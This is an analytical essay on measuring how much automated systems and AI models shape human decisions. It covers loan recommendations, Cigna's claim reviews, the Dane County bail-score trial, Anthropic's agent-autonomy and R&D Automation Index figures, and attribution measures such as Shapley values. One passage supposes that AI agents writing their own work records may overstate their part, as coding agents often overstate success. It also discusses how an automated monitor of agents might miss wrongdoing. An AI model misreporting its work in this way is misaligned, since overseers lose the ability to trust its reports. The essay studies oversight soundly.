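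Even a reviewer who catches most errors may do harm by overruling correct decisions. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 claims and 50 of the refusals are wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones, which leaves 20. If she also reverses 2% of the 950 correct refusals, she adds 19 errors, for a total of 39, which is still fewer than 50. If she reverses 4%, she adds 38 and the total rises to 58. In both cases she has the same power to depart from the system and catches the same proportion of its mistakes.

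Defending a review duty requires evidence that reviewers with a normal workload reduce the total number of errors, or at least the most harmful ones. Override statistics can't show this unless someone also establishes which decisions were correct. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This might be a reason for stricter enforcement, but it doesn't establish that well-resourced reviewers would fail.

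Experiments in which reviewers miss errors support Green's view of their abilities, but they can't test his claim about legitimacy, that agencies adopt bad systems because the law requires a human check. Testing it would require internal documents, or a comparison between agencies with a review duty and similar ones without. A submission to the UK Parliament notes that the Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard in its automated detection of benefit fraud. This is the kind of reassurance Green has in mind, but the department might have used the software without it. The same submission opposed loosening the rules because a human in the loop, though "not a panacea", does serve as a safety net.

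Green would replace the general duty with a requirement that an agency, before using an algorithm, justify the use and present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could scrutinise both. This would be slower and more expensive than appointing a reviewer, and a small council might not be able to run the necessary tests. But people would not have to sue, as Uber's drivers did, to find out whether the review was real.

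## What can decision records show about an AI system's influence?

Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it gave the court no figures on what its risk team did with the software's warnings. Even when an organisation keeps such figures, the most obvious ones are easy to misread.

The invented lender records the recommendation, the decision and the officer's signature for every loan. Suppose each of its two branches decides 1,000 applications, and the officer's decision matches the recommendation in 940 of them. Both branches have an agreement rate of 94% and an override rate of 6%. With only two possible decisions, these rates always add to 100%, so the override rate adds no information.

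### Two stories behind 94% agreement

Suppose the officer in Branch A, working alone, would have reached the same decision as the system in 930 cases. After reading the recommendations, she changes her mind in 10 of the other 70 and overrides the system in 60. The officer in Branch B, working alone, would have agreed with the system in only 700 cases. Faced with completed forms and a long queue, she goes along with the system in 240 of the other 300 and overrides it in 60.

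| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have agreed with the system anyway | 930 | 700 |
| Disagreed at first, then followed the system | 10 | 240 |
| Disagreed and overrode the system | 60 | 60 |
| Final agreement | 940 | 940 |

The system changed 1% of decisions in Branch A and 24% in Branch B. Each figure is the final agreement rate minus the rate at which the officer would have agreed anyway, assuming she never abandons a view because the system shares it. When they disagreed with the system, the officer in Branch A gave way 14% of the time (10 out of 70) and the officer in Branch B 80% of the time (240 out of 300). The lender's three entries show only the last row of the table, which would be the same if the system had changed no decisions.

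The officer and the system can agree in most cases without having similar views about who is a bad risk. If each approves 97% of applicants and they choose their refusals independently, they will agree in about 94% of cases (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94), mostly because both approve nearly everyone. Out of 1,000 applicants, the system would recommend refusing 30, and the officer would refuse about one of those 30.

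### Recording a judgement before the recommendation appears

The most useful extra record is the officer's view before she sees the system's recommendation. In Branch A she already writes this down, so the lender only has to keep it, with timestamps showing she saved it before the recommendation appeared. In Branch B the form comes already filled in, so the lender would have to hide the recommendation on a sample of files and ask for the officer's view first.

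A simpler record shows which screen the officer opened first. If she saw the recommendation before the application, the file contains no evidence of an independent view. But she may still have formed one afterwards, and an officer who opens the application first may just click through it to reach the recommendation.

Asking for a first view can also change the officer's behaviour. If she knows a recommendation is coming, she may put less effort into her own assessment, as Athey and colleagues' model predicts. Her first view may then be worse than the decision she would have made alone. She may also defend a view because she has put it in writing, in which case the system would have less influence on the sampled files than on ordinary ones.

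### Which overrides, and do they last?

Officers with the same 6% override rate can behave very differently, depending on which recommendations they override. Suppose a system recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 applicants and approving the rest, and an officer overrides 60 of its recommendations. If all 60 were refusals, she rejected most of the refusals it recommended and is clearly not just accepting whatever it recommends. If all 60 were approvals, she accepted every refusal.

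If a manager reverses 45 of the officer's 60 overrides, the system's recommendation stands in 985 of the 1,000 cases, although the officer's override rate is still 6%. The lender therefore needs to record the final outcome as well as the officer's decision. Even if the manager never reverses an override, officers may have learned to override the system only when they are sure the manager will agree.

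Penalties for overriding the system are harder to find in the records. NaviHealth's reported target of staying within 1% of the program's prediction would not appear in any count of overrides. The lender could compare how long officers take to override a recommendation with how long they take to accept one, and log the override forms that they open and then abandon. It could also check whether an officer overrides the system less often after a manager first reverses one of her overrides. A drop might mean she is afraid to disagree or has learned that the system was right.

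### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Review times can rule out some accounts of what a reviewer did. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the American health insurer Cigna uses to check bills for certain tests and treatments. Software compares the procedure on the bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two don't match on Cigna's list, one of the company's doctors signs a refusal on medical grounds. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

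One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. In the same period, Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for a different kind of review, requests for approval before treatment, according to a ProPublica follow-up republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. Doctors complained that even four minutes was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, 121,000 claims would take more than 8,000 hours, and January and February contain only 1,416. If the figures are accurate, the doctor can't have studied each patient's file. A long review time would be much weaker evidence that a doctor had studied a file, because it can stay open while nobody reads it.

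Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports that, according to Cigna, a physician individually reviews the mismatched claims and receives no more than 50 at a time. At the reported average time per claim, reviewing 50 would take one minute. Cigna also said in a published reply that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that patients have already had the treatment, and that a doctor whose claim fails can correct the diagnosis code or appeal.

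A quick review can be adequate if the list is medically sound and the only question is whether two codes match, because more time would change few answers. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each by hand would be an "administrative hassle". But many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

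The list can also be wrong about a patient. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test confirmed that he had a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that the chair of a House of Representatives committee wrote to Cigna in May 2023 about the high rate of successful appeals. As with nH Predict, that rate can't be applied to the people who never appealed.

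Cigna (2023) said that PxDx was "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and Cigna (2025) again denied that it was an algorithm when answering a lawsuit. The system's influence doesn't depend on that label. As with any fixed rule, control lies mainly with whoever writes the list. An internal presentation from 2014 is better evidence of the list's influence than the review times are. Cigna was then paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review, and it estimated that adding the test to the list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. The estimate compares outcomes with and without the test on the list, but it is a forecast, and its baseline was paying every claim rather than having a doctor read each file.

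No court has yet decided how much the doctors contributed. In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let some of the patients' claims proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In August 2026 the two sides were still questioning witnesses, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

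### Cases that no person sees

Cigna also says that PxDx automatically approves and pays 94% of the claims it checks. (The lender's agreement rate is the same by coincidence.) No doctor needs to look at these claims, so the software's decision to pay is final. The figure is consistent with the 300,000 reported refusals, which would have come from at least five million claims if the same rate held in early 2022.

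Agreement and override rates leave out cases that never reach a person. Suppose the lender's website had automatically refused another 500 applicants before either officer saw them, all of whom would otherwise have gone to one branch. If that branch's officer refused 100 of the 1,000 applicants who reached her, five out of six of the branch's refusals would have involved no person, but her override rate would still be 6%.

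The number removed can also exaggerate the system's influence. Some of the 500 may be applications that any officer would refuse, such as duplicates or those from people too young to borrow. The lender should record the reason for each automatic refusal and send a sample of the refused files to an officer without saying that the system rejected them.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

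Even good records of human involvement can give conflicting impressions. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

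People appear to supervise less as they gain experience if we count only approvals, but more if we count only interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking every step and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

Users interrupt an AI system for several reasons, not only to override it. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. A single interruption rate combines these cases, even though they have different implications for who decided what.

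Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these percentages as upper bounds. But Anthropic's records don't show whether a customer's staff review the work later.

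Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the Cigna case supports part of the argument, since every PxDx refusal had a doctor's signature and would count as having a human in the loop.

### How much of its AI research does Claude "lead"?

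In September 2026 Anthropic published the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its own research and development its models perform. The company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February.

"Leads" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI, which published a list of over sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 according to how far it thought current AI systems had automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels in Anthropic's version:

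- *AL0*: AI plays no part.
- *AL3*: AI collaborates, performing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- *AL4*: AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.
- *AL5*: AI works fully autonomously, from identifying a problem to deploying the solution.

Anthropic put more than 90% of its work at AL3 or above and none at AL5. At AL4 a person still sets the task and can stop it. The 26% therefore measures how much of the work Claude carries out with only light direction, not how often Claude's preferences determine what Anthropic researches. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, blurs this distinction by changing "leads" to "drives", which sounds more like control.

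Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings from internal work records such as Slack messages. Nearly two-thirds of the work is at AL3, so errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 matter a great deal. If the models wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19%, not 26%. If they made errors at the same rate in February, that month's figure would also be too high, so these errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase unless little work had reached AL3 by then. A more worrying possibility is that agents increasingly write the records themselves and overstate their part in the work, as coding agents often overstate their success. Outsiders could test this by rating a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's scores. Evaluators from several outside organisations may be able to do this, because Anthropic has said it will give them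 access similar to its own employees'.

Anthropic also reported that an automated monitor analysed more than a billion decisions by the company's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Like the lender's override rate, this block rate could mean that the agents rarely did anything wrong or that the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human.

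In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's earlier evidence on how far AI had automated its research. It found that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted earlier research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. The index avoids some of these problems because it relies on work records. But METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. The same objection would apply to taking reassurance from the absence of work at AL5.

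In November METR published its own estimate of the speed-up, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause, and its best guess was that AI accounted for much of the speed-up.

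METR's estimate is closer to a measure of influence than the 26%, because it concerns how much slower the research would have been without AI. Claude could lead a quarter of the work yet barely speed it up if people would have finished those tasks quickly anyway, and it could speed up research a great deal by removing a few bottlenecks while leading very little of the work. But METR had no otherwise identical company working without AI as a comparison, and it cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to messier tasks that are hard to grade.

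ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic removed details from METR's report about what is driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

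## How can influence be measured by experiment?

METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without AI. For routine decisions, an organisation can create this kind of comparison by randomised withholding. The system scores every case as usual, but the person deciding sees the score in only a random half. Since the two halves contain similar cases, any difference between them beyond chance comes from showing the score. The system has to score the other half too, because otherwise nobody could tell how often the person agrees with it without seeing the score.

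### The lender's trial

Suppose the invented lender runs this trial on 1,000 applications in each branch and hides the credit adviser's recommendation in 500 of them. When officers see the recommendation, they agree with it 94% of the time in both branches, as before. Until now the lender could only guess how often they would have agreed anyway, and the 93% and 70% supposed earlier turn out to be too high:

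| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the recommendation shown | 94% | 94% |
| Agreement with the recommendation hidden | 88% | 60% |
| Net effect of showing it | 6 points | 34 points |
| Net effect as a share of contested cases | 50% | 85% |

Contested cases are those in which the officer, deciding alone, would have disagreed with the system. They make up 12% of applications in Branch A and 40% in Branch B. The officer in Branch A gives way in half of these cases (6 out of 12), and the officer in Branch B gives way in 85% (34 out of 40).

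These last two percentages assume that the advice never causes anyone to do the opposite. An officer who distrusts the adviser might approve an applicant because it recommended refusal, and each such case would cancel out one in which she changed her decision to follow the advice. If the recommendation caused her to switch to the recommended decision in 10% of cases and away from it in 4%, the net effect would still be 6 points, but 14% of her decisions would have changed.

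The lender can't tell how often officers moved away from the advice, but it was in at most 6% of cases, because they disagreed with only 6% of the recommendations they saw. The adviser therefore changed between 6% and 18% of decisions in Branch A and between 34% and 46% in Branch B. Even with the highest figure for Branch A and the lowest for Branch B, it changed nearly twice as many decisions in Branch B.

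When the lender hides the recommendation in Branch B, it also has to replace the completed form with a blank one and drop the required justification. The 34 points therefore measure the combined effect of the recommendation, the completed form and the required justification. To find out how much of the effect comes from the form, the lender could add a third group of cases, in which the officer sees the recommendation beside a blank form and can reject it without giving a justification.

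### A risk score for judges in Dane County

Courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

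*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county split the cases into two groups. A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which numbers were coming up.

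The researchers analysed early data on 1,891 people, counting only the first hearing for each. They found that the PSA had little overall effect on how severe the judge's decisions were. Signature bonds went to 705 of the 943 people in the group without a printout and 705 of the 948 in the group with one.

But a score can change who gets cash bail without changing how many people do. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw. Their counts give these rates:

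| | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bonds, all cases | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond when the PSA recommended one | 85% | 89% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The printout made judges harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, and the two effects almost cancelled out. Judges' agreement with the advice rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10. Assuming the printout led no judge to move away from the advice, it changed the decision in about 19% of the cases where the judge would otherwise have disagreed with it, a far smaller share than in either of the lender's branches. "Recommendation" therefore seems a fair label for the PSA's output in this court. Judges also had a lot of other information, such as a police officer's sworn account of the arrest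 and sometimes details of the person's job and family.

Some of the 5.6 points may come from judges reacting to the criminal history on the same printout, rather than to the recommendation. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the lawyers on both sides also had access to the PSA in those cases. Some of its influence may therefore have come through their arguments.

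### Influence without improvement

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the PSA made judges' decisions more accurate. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because of random assignment, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges in one group require cash bail from more of these people, a smaller share of that group will get a signature bond and stay out of trouble. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference in unnecessary bail between the groups without knowing how common it was in either.

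The researchers found no significant improvement in accuracy. They also estimated that always following the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decisions to the judge.

In January 2024 Griffin and colleagues summarised the final results for the county. The PSA had shifted decisions towards its recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. But the researchers found no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

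The researchers' best guess is that the PSA was poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones, and that bail itself rarely changed what people did. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a lenient bond but not on a stricter one. So a system can influence decisions, including whether someone has to pay bail, without measurably affecting the outcomes it was meant to improve. An organisation that looked only at those outcomes would wrongly conclude that nobody was using the score.

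### Following advice that is always wrong

Withholding a recommendation doesn't show what would happen if the recommendation were wrong. The lender shouldn't give officers false recommendations about real applicants, but researchers can test this with quiz questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI assistant. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much people still relied on it.

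The results depended on whether people learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without it, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. People started with high trust, rather than building it up with a good assistant, and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

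In another experiment, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. Conversations with an AI were also much more persuasive than simply being told which answer it recommended. A system that discusses a case with an officer might therefore have more influence than one that displays the same recommendation on a form.

The questions were difficult enough that students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. The first experiment kept 123 participants, all students, and its fifth question was the one each person had felt least sure about. Loan officers have training and more at stake, so they may be harder to persuade. But they often lack the feedback that protected the students, because they may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays and usually never learn whether a refused one would have.

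### Rejecting advice that is right

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. A group of people can do both. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. Most overrides were mistakes, since participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%.

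If participants had always followed the AI, they would have been right in 75% of trials. With their overrides, they were right in at most 63.9% (the 54.2% in which they followed correct advice, plus the 9.7% in which they overrode incorrect advice). The override rate alone would not show this loss of accuracy.

The researchers also varied how the interface presented the advice. With one version, people followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode incorrect advice 43.8% of the time. With another, they followed correct advice 77.4% of the time and overrode incorrect advice 35.4% of the time. The second version made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, but no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. Changing the interface can therefore shift influence between a person and a system without improving the person's judgement.

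### Weight of advice

Agreement rates suit yes-or-no decisions, but many decisions are about amounts. Researchers often study these by recording a person's estimate, giving them advice, and recording their final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures for such experiments. The switch fraction is how often people change their initial answer to adopt the advice. Weight of advice is how far they move towards it:

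weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose an officer plans to lend £100,000, the adviser recommends £160,000, and she lends £145,000. The weight of advice is (145 − 100) / (160 − 100) = 45/60 = 0.75, so she moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 1 means she adopted it completely, and a negative weight means she moved away from the recommendation. The landlord in the RealPage example, who moved four-fifths of the way to the proposed rent, gave the advice a weight of 0.8.

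The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to what the person already thought. If the officer plans to lend £100,000, the adviser recommends £101,000 and she lends £103,000, the weight is 3, which is a poor measure of her trust in the adviser. If the advice matches her plan exactly, the formula divides by zero. An average weight can also mislead, because an average of 0.5 might mean that everyone moves halfway towards the system's advice or that half of them copy it and half ignore it.

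People also revise their estimates when they look at a file again, even without advice. The lender could measure this by asking randomly chosen officers to reconsider without seeing a recommendation.

### Douer and Meyer's measure of responsibility

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an organisation gives a person, from causal responsibility, what the person actually contributes to the outcome. This resembles the distinction between formal and real authority.

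Their measure uses entropy, written *H*, which is the amount of uncertainty about something. A yes-or-no outcome has an entropy of 1 bit if both answers are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. If *Z* is the final action and *Y* is everything the automation contributed, the human's responsibility is

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know what the automation did. If the human always does what the system recommends, no uncertainty remains and the human's responsibility is 0. It is also 0 if the human always does the opposite, because the recommendation still determines the decision. If the action is statistically independent of the recommendation, the human's responsibility is 1.

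Suppose the lender's adviser recommends refusing half of all applicants, and the officer overrides 6% of its refusals and 6% of its approvals. Then *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is about 0.33, so her responsibility is 0.33. The formula gives the same result for both branches because, like the agreement rate, it uses only the recommendations and the final decisions.

The hidden half of the trial shows this problem. In Branch A, the officer's decisions match 88% of the recommendations she never sees. With the same even split between refusals and approvals, the formula would give her a responsibility of 0.53, although she made every decision without the system's help. The formula can also overstate an officer's responsibility, since one who decided by tossing a coin would score 1.

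The measure is more useful for comparing designs before installation, when an engineer can specify what the human and the machine will each know. Douer and Meyer apply it to a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to a human. They find that the human's responsibility is often low even when the human has major functions, and conclude that broad policies of keeping a human "in the loop" are misleading. Their calculations assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the automation is, and works in conditions that don't change. A tired or badly trained operator might be less useful even if their erratic decisions raised the score.

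### Dividing a result among agents

When several AI agents work together, an organisation may want to know how much each one contributes. The Shapley value, from the mathematics of cooperation, answers this by adding the agents one at a time, recording how much each improves the result when it joins, and averaging over every possible order. For agent *i* in a team of *n*, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

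where the sum covers every group *S* of the other agents, including the empty group, and *v* is the result that a group achieves.

Suppose a company has a "manager" agent and a "worker" agent, and tests them on the same set of tasks in every combination:

| Agents present | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Manager only | 25% |
| Worker only | 70% |
| Both | 75% |

An existing program completes 20% of the tasks without either agent, 25% with only the manager, 70% with only the worker, and 75% with both. The manager adds 5 points whether it joins first (25 − 20) or second (75 − 70), so its Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 5 points. The worker adds 50 points in either order (70 − 20 or 75 − 25). The agent called "manager" is therefore responsible for about a tenth of the total improvement of 55 points.

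The averaging matters when the agents depend on each other. If the two together completed 90% of the tasks, the manager would add 5 points by joining first and 20 by joining second, so its value would be 12.5 and the worker's would be 57.5. The manager would then be useful mainly because it improved the worker's results.

Shapley values also handle backups, such as two scoring tools that flag the same applicant when either flag is enough for a refusal. Whichever flag we add first causes the refusal, so the Shapley value gives each tool half. Douer and Meyer describe another model, which gives a party responsibility of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that party's action made a difference. Here *N* is 1, because one flag becomes decisive once the other is removed, so each tool again gets half.

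Researchers have begun using Shapley values on teams of language models. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) tests a system in which agents of different sizes propose plans, score each other's proposals as a jury, and share a memory of earlier work. To calculate an agent's value, the researchers remove it from all of these roles. They found that the largest agent contributed through its scoring, even though the system saved money by choosing smaller agents to do the tasks. A log of which agent completed each task would not have shown this. When the researchers added the shared memory, the largest agent's value fell and the smaller agents' values generally rose.

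*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes using Shapley values to reward agents during training. An agent gets a negative value if teams tend to do worse when it joins, so the method can also identify a harmful manager. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) connects this work to measures of voting power, in which a member's influence depends on whether its vote can change the outcome, not just on having a seat. The same distinction applies to SKAI's seat on the board.

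The number of combinations to test doubles with each added agent, from four with two agents to 1,024 with ten. The company has to run each combination many times because the agents' behaviour varies. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) adds that an agent's contribution to a long task may not have a visible effect until much later, which makes its value hard to measure directly.

A company also has to choose what *v* measures. If *v* measures success, an agent that chooses between two equally good suppliers for a contract has a value of zero, even though the choice matters a great deal to the suppliers. To measure the agent's influence over that choice, *v* should be the probability that a particular supplier wins.

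### How many cases a trial needs

With 500 applications in each half, the 95% interval is roughly 2 to 10 points for the lender's 6-point effect in Branch A and about 29 to 39 points for the 34-point effect in Branch B. With only 50 applications in each half, the intervals would widen to about −5 to 17 points in Branch A and 19 to 49 in Branch B, so the lender couldn't be confident that the recommendation had any effect in Branch A. A small organisation can therefore detect a system that dominates its decisions, but it can't easily show that a system has little influence.

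Effects on particular groups are even harder to measure. In the Dane County data, Imai and colleagues saw signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, but they call this evidence only suggestive. Only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, split about evenly between the experiment's two groups.

### Is it fair to withhold a recommendation?

If a system helps people make better decisions, hiding its output may harm those whose cases are decided without it. In Dane County, half of all eligible defendants appeared in court without a PSA for two and a half years, according to Clark-Bernhardt's 2019 memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. James Greiner, the Harvard law professor who helped run the trial, defends such experiments in Harvard Law Today's *transforming law into a science*. He argues that judges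 and lawyers should learn from medicine and rely on randomised trials more than on anecdote and personal experience.

The results support him in this case, because defendants without a PSA had no worse outcomes on any of the measures. If anything, defendants with a score of 5 whose judges did see it had the most reason to complain, since they were less likely to get a signature bond and public safety did not measurably improve. Nobody could have known this in 2017. The county started printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

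Withholding a system's output is harder to justify when there is already good evidence that the system prevents serious harm, as there may be for a program that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. A hospital could leave the warnings on and ask a second doctor to review copies of some files with the warnings removed. No patient would lose the protection, but the second doctor would know that her answers didn't affect anyone and might take less care.

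### People who adapt to the system

A judge who sees the PSA in half of her cases may learn what it tends to recommend and apply the same pattern in the other half. Her decisions would then agree with the PSA more often even when she doesn't see it, and the trial would understate the PSA's influence. Imai and colleagues assume that showing the PSA in one case doesn't affect decisions in another, and they report evidence consistent with this. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to study how an experiment's design can change the effect it measures.

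One solution is to randomise officers instead of cases, so that some always see the recommendation and others never do. This prevents officers from learning its patterns in one case and using them in the next, but it requires far more officers than the lender's two branches have.

In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) ran a randomised trial with the credit committees of a bank that lends to small businesses. Committee members put in more effort and got more done when they expected a score to become available. By contrast, Athey and colleagues' model predicts that people make less effort when they can rely on a machine. Perhaps the committee members expected the score to expose careless work. The scores also reduced managers' involvement in approving loans, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms moved real authority down to the committees.

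The lender therefore has to decide what to tell its officers about whether they will see a recommendation. Officers who know that none is coming may work differently from those who expect to see one after recording their decisions. Comparing the two groups would measure the effect of expecting a recommendation separately from the effect of reading it.

A trial also measures influence only while it runs. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who received feedback changed how much they relied on an assistant within five conversations. Over several years, officers might discover the adviser's weaknesses, or they might lose the skill to assess a file without it. The lender could keep hiding the recommendation in a small random share of cases and track whether agreement in those cases changes.

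### Influence before the final step

The lender's trial starts when an application reaches an officer, so it misses any applicants the website's filter has already refused, such as the 500 in the earlier example.

To measure the filter's influence, the lender has to randomise at the filter. It could pick 50 of the 500 refused applications at random and send them to an officer as ordinary applications, without the adviser's recommendation. If the officer approved 20, the filter would be changing the result for about 40% of the people it refuses, or roughly 200 of the 500. With only 50 files, the true figure could plausibly be between about 130 and 270.

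The lender also has to remove the adviser's summary and give the officer the application itself. If the lender hides only the word "refuse" and leaves the summary at the top of the file, the summary may still sway the officer, and the lender would then count her refusal as an independent judgement that happened to match the recommendation.
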